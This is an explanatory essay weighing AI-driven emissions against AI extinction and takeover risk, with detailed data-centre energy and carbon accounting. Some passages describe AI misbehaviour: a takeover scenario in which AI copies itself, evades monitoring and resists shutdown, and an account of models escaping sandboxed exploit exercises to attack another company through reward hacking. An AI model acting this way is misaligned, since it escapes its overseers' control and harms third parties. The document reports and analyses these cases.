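# AI-accelerated climate change compared with AI extinction scenarios: which harm is more likely, and which matters more

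## What is being compared, and what does "more likely" mean here?

Artificial intelligence could harm people on a very large scale in at least two ways. It could speed up climate change, because the computers that run it use a lot of electricity and because people use it for work that emits greenhouse gases. It could also cause human extinction, through a weapon that someone builds with its help or through AI systems that escape human control. The climate harm would build up over decades, whereas people usually imagine extinction as sudden. Some researchers and commentators hold that the climate harm, together with other gradual economic and environmental damage, is more likely than extinction. Whether they are right depends on the evidence about energy, warming and AI, and on which of several things they mean by "more likely".

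### Extinction and takeover

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from the US news outlet Axios, experts worry about two broad paths from AI to such a catastrophe. People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. In the first case, a small group might use an AI system to help make a biological weapon that the group could not have made alone. In the second, developers might build a system that is more capable than they are and turns out to have different goals, and it might then copy itself, evade monitoring and resist being switched off. An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will.

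Takeover and extinction overlap, but either could happen without the other. A takeover might leave people alive but powerless, which would still be an existential catastrophe because they could no longer decide their own future. An engineered plague might kill everyone without a takeover.

The Statement on AI Risk, published by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention climate change, though the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed it, and it does not rank AI against other risks. Dan Hendrycks, the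 center's director, said at the time that societies can manage several risks at once.

People who work on AI often estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Two people who give the same figure may be forecasting different things, because they may define doom differently. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Even one person's answer can change a lot with the definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20%, but the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly 50%. Estimates also cover different periods, and some assume that superhuman AI will arrive while others leave that open.

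### Three routes from AI to the climate

AI's most direct effect on the climate comes from data centres, the buildings that house the servers on which companies train and run their models. Generating electricity for these buildings causes operational emissions, which are much higher for a server running on coal power than for the same server on wind power. Making the chips, servers and buildings also causes emissions, called embodied emissions, before the servers are used. Of AI's effects on the climate, this one is the easiest to measure, at least in principle, because electricity use is metered and hardware purchases can be counted.

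How people use AI can also raise or lower emissions. An oil company can use it to find and pump more oil, and the emissions from burning that oil will not appear in any data centre's accounts. A grid operator can use the same kind of software to fit more wind power onto the grid. Any emissions savings may shrink, since people tend to use more of something when efficiency makes it cheaper.

The broadest route is economic growth. If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will make, move and buy more, and much of that takes energy. Total emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. As a made-up example, if output grows by 3% a year while emissions per unit fall by 3%, total emissions stay about level. If AI lifts growth to 5% and changes nothing else, emissions rise by about 2% a year. If AI also speeds up clean technology, so that emissions per unit fall by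 6% a year, total emissions fall by about 1% a year. So this route, too, could raise or lower emissions, and its effect is much harder to attribute to AI than electricity use is.

By whatever route AI contributes to climate change, its share of the harm is only the warming that happens with AI minus the warming that would have happened without it. The world was warming long before chatbots existed, so comparing AI takeover with all of climate change is different from comparing it with AI's addition to climate change.

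### From tonnes to degrees

To judge how much AI's added emissions matter, we need to know how much the world already emits. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's yearly emissions report, puts human greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 GtCO2e, about the same as in 2024. GtCO2e means billions of tonnes (gigatonnes) of all greenhouse gases, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Such totals are uncertain. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2024 total at 56.8 GtCO2e, give or take 5.5.

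Carbon dioxide makes up most of this. The newest figures come from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which projected in November that 2026 emissions would be 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and 5.1 billion from changes in land use such as deforestation. An industry's share depends on which total is used. One that emits 380 million tonnes of CO2 a year accounts for 1% of fossil CO2 but only about 0.65% of all greenhouse gases.

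The warming from CO2, though, depends on the running total of what people have emitted since industrialisation began, rather than on yearly totals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reaffirmed this with high confidence in its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias et al.). The main reason is that CO2 lasts. According to the summary, land and ocean have taken up about 56% of each year's human emissions over the past six decades. The rest stays in the air, much of it for centuries. Methane mostly breaks down within a couple of decades, so a steady flow of it eventually holds the temperature roughly steady, while a steady flow of CO2 keeps raising it.

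Warming rises in close to a straight line with total CO2 emissions because some opposing effects happen to cancel. As CO2 builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps a little less additional heat, but land and ocean also absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted. If emissions stopped, the oceans would keep warming towards a new balance, which would push air temperatures up, but they would also keep absorbing CO2, which would pull temperatures down. Warming therefore roughly stops when CO2 emissions reach net zero, and does not stop before then.

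Climate scientists call the slope of this line the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, or TCRE. It is the warming per tonne, and one can write it as

warming = TCRE × total CO2 emitted.

The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a chance of at least two in three. Forster and colleagues still used 0.45°C in their 2026 update. At that value, 100 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by 0.045°C, with a likely range of 0.027°C to 0.063°C. One year of global CO2 emissions adds about 0.02°C. This agrees well with the UN Environment Programme's finding, reported in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, that every five years of emissions at current levels raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

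The ratio can also convert a temperature limit into the amount of CO2 that people can still emit. Forster and colleagues start from 1.5°C, subtract the average human-caused warming of the past decade (1.24°C) and set aside 0.10°C for future warming from other causes. That leaves 0.16°C, or about 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of the decade. People have already emitted most of that. For an even chance of staying under 1.5°C, about 130 billion tonnes remain from the start of 2026, a little more than three years of emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimates 150 billion. Human-caused warming had already reached 1.37°C in 2025, and Forster and colleagues expect it to pass 1.5°C around 2030.

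The ratio does not depend on who emitted the CO2 or why, so a tonne from a data centre's gas turbine warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car. Any amount an industry emits adds some warming, but a small amount cannot cause a large rise in temperature by itself.

However, TCRE covers only CO2. Ten years of CO2 emissions at the present rate cause about 0.19°C of warming, yet Forster and colleagues find that human activity is warming the world by 0.27°C per decade. Part of the gap comes from other greenhouse gases and part from cleaner air, since some of the fine particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and had been masking some of the warming. Using a CO2e figure in the formula therefore gives only an approximation, and a rougher one when methane is a big part of the total, as it can be with natural gas. The formula also estimates only temperature, and damage may not rise in proportion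 to warming. The IPCC could not rule out abrupt changes such as strongly increased melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, and it judged that such low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes become more probable as the world gets hotter.

### Three readings of "a more likely harm"

Suppose someone says that AI is more likely to harm us through the climate than through a takeover. They could mean any of these:

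- (a) Some harm of this kind is more probable. It is more likely that AI's emissions hurt people than that AI wipes people out.
- (b) Its expected harm is greater. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be.
- (c) It is the more probable route to extinction. If AI does bring about the end of humanity, it will more likely do so through a ruined climate than through a takeover or a weapon.

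These senses are easy to confuse, and (a) can be true while (b) and (c) are both false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a homeowner has a 1 in 10 chance over the coming year of a leaking pipe that costs £500 to repair, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fire that destroys the house, a loss of £300,000. The leak is 200 times as probable, so it is the more likely harm in sense (a). But the expected harm is £50 from the leak and £150 from the fire, and only the fire could leave the family without a house.

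Changing the numbers can reverse the expected-harm answer without changing the answer about losing the house. If a leak cost £2,000, its expected harm would be £200, which is more than the fire's, but the fire would still be the more likely way to lose the house. So (b) can be true while (c) is false, and showing that climate harm from AI is large in expectation does not show that it threatens human survival.

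Each reading needs different evidence. Reading (a) depends on how much harm counts. If any extra warming counts, the comparison sets a very low threshold for climate harm and the highest possible one for AI takeover. A fairer test might use the same threshold for both, say a million deaths, and AI disasters short of extinction, such as a huge cyberattack on power and water systems, would then count too. Reading (b) requires measuring the size of each harm in a common unit, as well as estimating its probability. That is hard when one outcome is extinction, because people disagree about whether to count only the deaths of everyone alive or also the loss of all later generations. For (c), the size of ordinary climate damage doesn't matter, only the chance that AI's extra warming leads to something nobody survives, probably through famine, war or some other chain of events.

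Under all three readings, the comparison is also difficult because the two sides' probabilities are different kinds of number. The range for TCRE rests on temperature records, emissions data and physical models, and new measurements can correct it. p(doom) has no comparable basis. Hinton, who has offered his own estimate, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted by Axios. That is a reason to distrust the exact figures, but not to think the true probability is low, since a wild guess can be too high or too low. The climate side also involves guesswork. TCRE converts tonnes of emissions into degrees of warming fairly reliably, but researchers still have to forecast how many tonnes AI will add, which depends on how fast the industry grows, what powers it and what people use it for.

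## Who says climate harm from AI is the likelier danger, and how does the argument run?

The argument that AI will hurt people through climate change rather than through a takeover is at least two years old. But most of the texts that make it were written in the autumn of 2026, in response to a burst of extinction warnings from people in the AI industry.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate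 breaks containment*. It became much bigger news when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed it. His team studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Such estimates had circulated among AI researchers for years. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly", which does not necessarily mean extinction. The day after Coxon's post, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to the science writer Philip Ball in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Within days Amodei published an essay calling on companies and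 governments to "pace" the most advanced AI.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. The summary above Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes the most direct claim, that "the greater threat is environmental". In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit (2026) wrote that friends who work on climate told her nobody needs to wonder whether AI might destroy the world, because the companies behind it are burning enough fossil fuel to do so now. In November Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, asked why Anthropic's idea of safe AI leaves out the company's own effect on the climate.

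### The fullest version

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), a group of six philosophers and computer scientists, make the argument at greatest length in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not about to kill us, but that the race to build it could help to wreck the climate. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

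They start from the claim that a sizeable p(doom) only makes sense if companies will soon build AGI. They then try to show that nobody has good grounds to expect this. Their target is a recent paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Hattiangadi and colleagues give several reasons for doubt:

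- Progress in AI depends on many things, including model architecture, hardware, data and training environments. Any of these could become a bottleneck, and Chan and colleagues do not specify exactly what progress would set off an explosion.
- The missing piece could be an idea. AGI might need breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made yet.
- No one has a roadmap to AGI. If someone knew how to build it, they argue, that person would have built it already.
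- The forecast therefore relies on AI systems working out the answer by themselves. Writing and debugging code is weak evidence that they can, and if people cannot build machines more intelligent than themselves, it is unclear why the machines they do build should manage it.

They conclude that the expectation of AGI is pure speculation, so any rational p(doom) is tiny.

The bottlenecks are a good reason not to be confident about 2028, but a much weaker reason for a tiny p(doom), because someone who doesn't know what AGI requires can't know that it is far off. If, to use invented numbers, the bottlenecks cut the chance of AGI within ten years to 20%, and AGI would bring a 10% chance of extinction, p(doom) would be 2%, which is well below Hubinger's figure but not minuscule. The last reason in the list would also rule out chess programs that beat every human player, yet programmers have written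 them without knowing how to play that well themselves. The argument has little bearing on people using AI as a weapon, since a group that wants help with an engineered plague may not need AGI to get it.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also dispute accounts of the incident that gave the September warnings much of their force. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which models exploit software flaws that the designers planted inside sealed-off virtual machines. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Press reports described a swarm of AI agents that had gone rogue. The six researchers reply that the models have no intentions and were "reward hacking". This means completing a task in a way the designers did not intend, which even a robot vacuum cleaner can do. OpenAI had trained the models to be very persistent, removed many safeguards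 and left them running for weeks without adequate supervision. When the tasks seemed impossible, the models kept going and found flaws in real software.

This account is persuasive about who was to blame but less reassuring about the danger, because software can do a lot of damage without intending anything. People who worry about losing control of AI could accept all of it and still see a capable system doing something its makers had not asked for and failed to stop. The comparison with a robot vacuum cleaner, which is harmless because it can do so little, leaves open what happens as systems become more capable.

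Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a forecast that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, and expect fossil fuels to supply most of the increase because low-carbon power is growing too slowly. They do not make clear whether the 3% refers to all energy or only to electricity, which is about a fifth of the energy people use. They add that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100, and that even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe requires cutting emissions by 18% before the end of the decade. They argue that the race for AGI is instead pushing emissions up, and could hasten a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change in the climate becomes very hard to reverse. AI companies sometimes answer that AGI will solve the climate problem, but the researchers see little reason to think anyone will build it in time.

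Because they call climate change itself an existential risk, their argument comes closest to reading (c), the one about the more probable route to extinction. To support it, they would need to estimate the chance that AI's extra emissions cause a catastrophe the world would otherwise have escaped, and show that this chance is higher than p(doom). The figures of 3% of energy and 2.8°C of warming don't provide that estimate. All human emissions together could lead to 2.8°C, and AI accounts for only part of them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that p(doom) is tiny. If p(doom) is close enough to zero, even a very small climate risk from AI would be larger, but if it is 2%, the climate argument needs much stronger evidence.

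### Versions that claim less

Mark Gongloff, who covers climate change for Bloomberg Opinion, argues in a September column that AI is already harming people, whether the extinction warnings are a real cause for alarm or just brilliant marketing. The column also ran in Newsday as *AI is already damaging human life. We gave it a head start* (2026). He says the US government is contributing to the harm. The week of the column, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had scrapped requirements for fossil-fuel power plants to cut their future carbon emissions. Gongloff cites a *Financial Times* analysis of the 60 biggest US data centres under construction in August, which could together emit 101.5 MtCO2e a year, about as much as 24 million petrol cars.

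That is a lot for 60 sites, but about 0.17% of global emissions in 2025. Gongloff writes that droughts, heatwaves and floods will cost Americans trillions of dollars, but that is the damage from warming in general, and these data centres would cause a small part of it.

Much of Gongloff's evidence concerns pollution rather than climate. In Iowa, where data centres have pushed up demand, coal's share of electricity rose from 20.5% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Emissions of fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs, rose by more than half at each of the state's two biggest electric utilities. A group of former EPA staff counted more than 30 agency actions that loosened rules to benefit data centres, and estimated that the resulting pollution could cost Americans $21 billion a year. These harms arrive sooner than warming and are easier to trace to particular power plants. They strongly support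 reading (a), that some environmental harm from AI is more probable than extinction. They are not evidence about (c), and Gongloff does not say they are. He wants states to make developers prove that a data centre will not damage the environment, which is sensible however likely extinction from AI is.

In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) argues from the difference in evidence. Climate change has an enormous record of harm, including economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars and, by one estimate, 96,893 deaths in a single year from one cause, while AI catastrophe has no such record. Prideaux also objects to a meme that gave a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade, and traces the figure to a misreported survey of 272 AI experts. The experts judged that many kinds of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic outcome" by 2030,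 which the survey defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale.

The correction is right about the survey, but it does not apply to Hubinger, who did say extinction within a decade. Prideaux finds it galling that a loss of $100 billion sounds apocalyptic when AI causes it, while people treat the same loss from climate change as a matter for debate. Climate change has already produced a catastrophic outcome by the survey's standard. That supports reading (a) well, but only for climate change as a whole. Prideaux writes about the energy use of the internet "and inside it AI", and does not separate the damage that AI adds. Prideaux also does not deny the risk from AI.

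Two earlier texts have titles that suggest reading (c), but they argue for much less. Feffer (2025), in *AI Might Kill Us All, But Not the Way You Think*, first published in July 2024, suggests that AI could finish us off by using up all our electricity. The numbers are far too small for that. One is an estimate that adding ChatGPT to all nine billion daily web searches would take another 10 TWh of electricity a year, as much as 1.5 million people in the European Union use. That is about 0.03% of the roughly 30,000 TWh the world generates each year. Feffer's real concern is fairness. Rich countries are using electricity for chatbots during the hardest years of the energy transition, while in poorer countries a little more electricity can make the difference between life and death. This is a serious objection to how the world shares out electricity, but it doesn't depend on AI being a threat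 to human survival.

Oxford University Press' *The real existential threat of AI*, a blog essay from August 2024, uses its title phrase for AI's effect on the climate and the environment. However, it doesn't explain how AI's emissions could lead to extinction, and it accepts that rogue AI is also a matter for regulation. Its headline figure, up to 3.9% of global greenhouse gas emissions, covers all information and communication technology, of which AI is one part. The essay also says AI can save energy, for example by cooling data centres more efficiently and fitting more renewable power onto grids. It proposes that European law should cover the energy used to run models as well as to train them, and that governments should consider bringing data centres into emissions trading. "Existential" here seems to mean "very serious", and on that reading the essay supports (a) at most.

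None of these texts makes a worked case for reading (b), because none estimates how much damage AI's share of the warming would do.

### The shared argument, premise by premise

The authors differ in what they emphasise, but one can assemble a common argument from their texts:

1. AI already causes emissions, and they are growing. (Empirical)
2. Scientists understand well how emissions cause warming and how warming harms people. (Empirical)
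3. AI could cause extinction only through a long chain of uncertain steps, so extinction is improbable. (Empirical, though there are no past cases to test it against)
4. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and worry about extinction uses up some of what climate change needs. (Empirical)
5. When people cannot deal with every danger at once, they should put a probable harm ahead of an improbable one, even if the improbable one would be much worse. (A value judgement)

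Therefore AI's harm to the climate should come first.

Gongloff needs only the first two premises to argue for regulating data centres, while Hattiangadi and colleagues focus mostly on the third.

Premise 1 is true, but it leaves out the size of AI's emissions. Some prominent climate advocates think they are a minor problem. The former US vice president Al Gore has said that uncovered landfills emit many times more than all AI data centres, and Aniket Shah, who heads sustainability strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, does not count data-centre growth among the top five drivers of emissions. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben (2026), who quotes both in *Hold my (warm) beer*, agrees about the global total but replies that the load can still be huge in one place, as in Oregon, where data centres took about 23% of the electricity sold to customers in 2025.

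Premise 2 holds for gradual warming, where each extra tonne of CO2 adds a roughly predictable amount. It is much less secure for tipping points, which are among the least certain parts of climate science. So someone who uses tipping points to argue that climate change is an existential threat gives up some of the certainty that was supposed to distinguish the climate danger from the AI one.

The reasoning in premise 3 is sound, but the result depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to each step. If extinction needs five independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 80% a step it is about 33%, and it rises further if one step makes the next more likely or if several different routes lead to extinction. The climate route to extinction is a long chain too. AI's emissions would have to become large and stay large, push the climate past a threshold it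 would not otherwise have crossed, and set off famine or war that nobody survived. The climate chain is short under reading (a), where any harm counts, but under (c) both chains are long, so the length of one alone doesn't show which harm is more likely.

Both sides agree that attention is limited, but premise 4 also requires that the two causes compete for it. McKibben, for one, doubts that fear of AI will push climate change out of people's minds. A reader could also accept every fact above but reject premise 5, and therefore the conclusion, by caring more about the worst outcome than the most likely one.

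### Doubting extinction without blaming AI for the climate

These texts doubt the extinction scenarios and also argue that AI's emissions are the bigger danger, but many people hold the first view without the second. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Ball thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, an objection that does not depend on AI's emissions.

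Some writers fear both harms. McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, warns that American data centres are about to become "a giant new fossil-fuel burning country" and also treats Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings as important. He hopes a politician will take up both causes together. Andy Revkin, a journalist who has long covered climate change, told readers in September that they needed to look closely at the AI warnings even if climate was their main concern.

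*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* separates the two claims most clearly. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers wrote it in 2023 in reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They thought extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely and did not want it treated as a global priority. They also accepted something close to premises 4 and 5, and said that talk of extinction could distract people from more pressing matters, including climate change. They called accelerating climate change a civilisational risk, perhaps even an existential one.

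Yet they attributed little of it to AI. They wrote that the emissions from training and running AI models were "minuscule" compared with those of the computing sector as a whole, let alone those of construction and transport, which together produce more than a third of all carbon emissions. They expected both AI's energy use and its efficiency to increase, and thought it unclear whether AI would ever be among the biggest emitters. They pointed out that a company trains a large general model once, and people can then adapt it to many tasks that used to need separate training. They also expected AI to help with clean power and climate research. And because people build the data centres, people could always decide to stop expanding them.

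One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, which has an interest in both conclusions. But one can consistently believe that climate change deserves more concern than AI extinction and that AI contributes little to it, since the first is a ranking of two global problems and the second is a judgment about how much AI emits. Richards and colleagues made that second judgment before most of the current building boom.

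## How much electricity and carbon does AI use today?

Data centres used an estimated 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which house specialised chips for training and running AI models, grew by 50%. World electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

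The 485 TWh is slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, and most of it is not for AI. Data centres also run video streaming, online banking, maps and email. *How much electricity does AI consume?*, by the data scientist Ritchie, gives 155 TWh for AI-focused centres, about 0.5% of world electricity. The 50% growth implies that these centres used about 103 TWh in 2024, so they account for roughly three-quarters of the increase in data-centre demand. They now use about a third of all data-centre electricity, so it is no longer right to call AI's emissions minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole, as Richards and colleagues did in 2023.

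Ritchie estimates that AI uses less than 0.2% of all energy, not just electricity. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a 3% forecast, which matches the IEA's outlook for the share of electricity that all data centres will use, rather than AI alone.

### How the IEA gets its total

The IEA does not read the meters of individual buildings. It starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year and works out how much power each one draws. A server uses some power even when idle, and more as it gets busier:

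average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

A hypothetical AI server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load averages 6.8 kilowatts at 60% utilisation. The IEA then multiplies this by the data centre's power usage effectiveness, which is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Most of the difference is cooling. The world average was 1.38 in 2025, though the best large centres reach 1.1 to 1.2. At 1.2, the server accounts for about 8.2 kilowatts, or 71,000 kilowatt-hours over a year.

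This method covers servers whose owners publish nothing. But it depends on market research about shipments and on assumptions about how heavily servers are used, which the IEA takes from US data. The figure for AI covers AI-focused data centres, so it misses AI that runs on ordinary servers elsewhere and includes any other work those centres do.

Demand is concentrated in a few places. The US used 224 of the 485 TWh and China 117. Ritchie estimates that data centres take about 5% of US electricity, but more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

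### Energy per task

Published estimates of the electricity used to produce a short text answer are small and agree fairly well. The IEA quotes Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot and OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query. Researchers at Microsoft calculated a median of 0.34 Wh for very large models. Ritchie gives OpenAI's number little weight because its chief executive, Sam Altman, published it in a blog post without explaining the method, but the research group Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh. Ten such questions use about as much electricity as running a microwave for ten seconds.

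Outsiders can also run a freely available model on a test machine and measure how much electricity the chips use. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, does this and gives 0.05 Wh for a text answer from a medium-sized model and 0.31 Wh for one from a large model. These figures could be too low, because chips may account for only 50% to 60% of a data centre's electricity use. However, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes an accounting method for companies that use AI, cites research showing that benchmarks can overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times, because they leave out the energy providers save by serving millions of people at once.

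The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold fall for a Gemini prompt in the twelve months to May 2025. Better chips explain only a small part of this, because leading AI processors do only about 30–40% more computation per unit of electricity each year. Software has contributed more, partly because developers have trained smaller models to perform as well as older, larger ones. Servers also process many users' questions in one batch, so the chips don't have to load the model separately for each. They reuse work on text they have already processed, and calculate with less precise numbers where this does little harm.

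These gains multiply together. In a hypothetical example where chips become 1.35 times as efficient, models need a third as much computation, and better serving cuts the remaining energy by 60%, the energy per answer falls about tenfold.

That fall is for the same task, though, and people are giving AI much bigger tasks. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and each token takes more computation. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. An agent, which plans and carries out a job in several steps, calls the model repeatedly and feeds it the results of earlier steps. The IEA estimates that the medium-sized model that needs 0.05 Wh for a text answer would need about 50 Wh as a reasoning agent, a thousand times as much. The agent makes only four to six calls, so most of the difference comes from each call being much longer. Generating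 a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, depending on the video's length and resolution.

### From one question to a year of questions

To turn energy per query into emissions, one needs the number of queries and the carbon intensity of the electricity, meaning how much CO2 power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. For the carbon intensity, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimate an average of 545 grams for the largest US data centres. Taking OpenAI's 0.34 Wh:

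- One query uses 0.00034 kilowatt-hours and causes about 0.19 grams of CO2.
- A year of queries, about 913 billion, uses 0.31 TWh.
- At 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 170,000 tonnes of CO2.

This is about 0.0004% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions. If 1% of those prompts were jobs for a reasoning agent, at 100 Wh each (the 50 Wh for the chips, doubled to cover the rest of the building), those jobs would use 0.91 TWh a year, about three times as much as all the text queries in the example, and cause about 500,000 tonnes of CO2. A small shift toward such jobs can therefore add more emissions than a large increase in the number of users.

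Estimates of AI's electricity use go out of date quickly. Feffer's figure of 10 TWh a year for adding ChatGPT to every web search works out at about 3 Wh per search, roughly nine times OpenAI's 2025 figure.

Text queries cannot account for most of AI's electricity use. Ten billion queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use about 3.65 TWh a year. Ritchie compares this with the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used, which leaves about 98% unaccounted for. Training accounts for some of that, but Grok 4, one of the largest models, reportedly took only 0.31 TWh to train, and the IEA finds that most AI energy now goes on running models. Ritchie's best guess is that much of the rest goes on AI that people use without choosing to, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation, and on growing use by businesses.

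The 155 TWh figure comes from counting servers rather than adding up queries, so this gap is no reason to doubt it. But the gap means that multiplying the number of chatbot questions by the energy per question will badly underestimate AI's footprint.

### The emissions of the largest US data centres

Guidi and colleagues made the most detailed recent estimate of emissions from hyperscale data centres, the largest class, which run cloud services and AI. They identified 675 in the US and obtained usable data on 403, checking the buildings against satellite images. These 403 centres had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts and would use about 141 TWh if they all ran at full capacity for a year. Data centres keep capacity in reserve, so the researchers assumed an average load of 58% in their central case, which gives 82 TWh for May 2024 to April 2025.

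The researchers then estimated which power plants supplied the electricity. The US grid is divided into regions, in each of which one operator balances supply and demand. The researchers assumed that every plant in a region supplies its data centres in proportion to the plant's output, so a plant that generates 10% of the region's electricity is assumed to supply 10% of the data centres' demand. On this basis, fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, nuclear power 21% and renewables 25%. Emissions came to about 45 million tonnes of CO2, or between 37 and 54 million depending on the assumed load.

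The average of 545 grams per kilowatt-hour is nearly 50% higher than the US average of 370, because about 90% of the demand is in regions with dirtier power than the country as a whole. The higher figure is a useful correction to estimates that apply the national average. The 45 million tonnes covers all of the centres' work, not just AI, because the researchers could not separate the two. It also leaves out many hyperscale centres, all smaller ones and the emissions from making the hardware.

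### Why published totals differ so much

Two published totals can differ about tenfold even when the arithmetic in both is correct, partly because they cover different facilities. Data centres as a whole use about three times as much electricity as AI-focused ones, so labelling a figure for all data centres "AI" roughly triples the total.

Emissions also depend on the carbon intensity of the electricity, which in Guidi and colleagues' results ranges from 440 grams per kilowatt-hour for data centres in Oregon to 1,035 in Wyoming. Average carbon intensity covers all the plants on a grid, while marginal intensity covers the plants that run more because a new data centre has opened. These may be mostly gas plants even where much of the grid is clean. The marginal figure is a better measure of AI's own effect on the climate, but it is harder to estimate. Both figures can miss gas turbines that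 a data centre runs on its own site.

The largest differences come from how companies account for the clean power they buy. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most large companies follow, classes emissions from purchased electricity as Scope 2 and lets companies calculate them in two ways. The location-based method multiplies electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based method also counts contracts and certificates for clean power. If a company uses 100 gigawatt-hours from a grid that emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 50,000 tonnes. If it buys wind-power certificates for 95 of those gigawatt-hours, its market-based emissions can be as low as 2,500 tonnes, even though it still draws the same electricity from the same grid.

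The newest reports from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and from Microsoft show the effect clearly. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers Alphabet's figures for 2025, and Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* covers the year to June 2025.

| | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use (TWh) | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| Scope 2, location-based (MtCO2e) | 15.1 | 12.0 |
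| Scope 2, market-based (MtCO2e) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Capital goods, mainly servers and buildings (MtCO2e) | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The two companies' combined electricity use caused 5.5 MtCO2e of emissions by the market-based method and 27.2 MtCO2e by the location-based method. Adding emissions from capital goods raises the location-based figure to 45.2 MtCO2e, about eight times the market-based figure. Capital goods emissions are a good guide to embodied emissions, though they include some from offices and, in Alphabet's case, a small amount from products that customers use.

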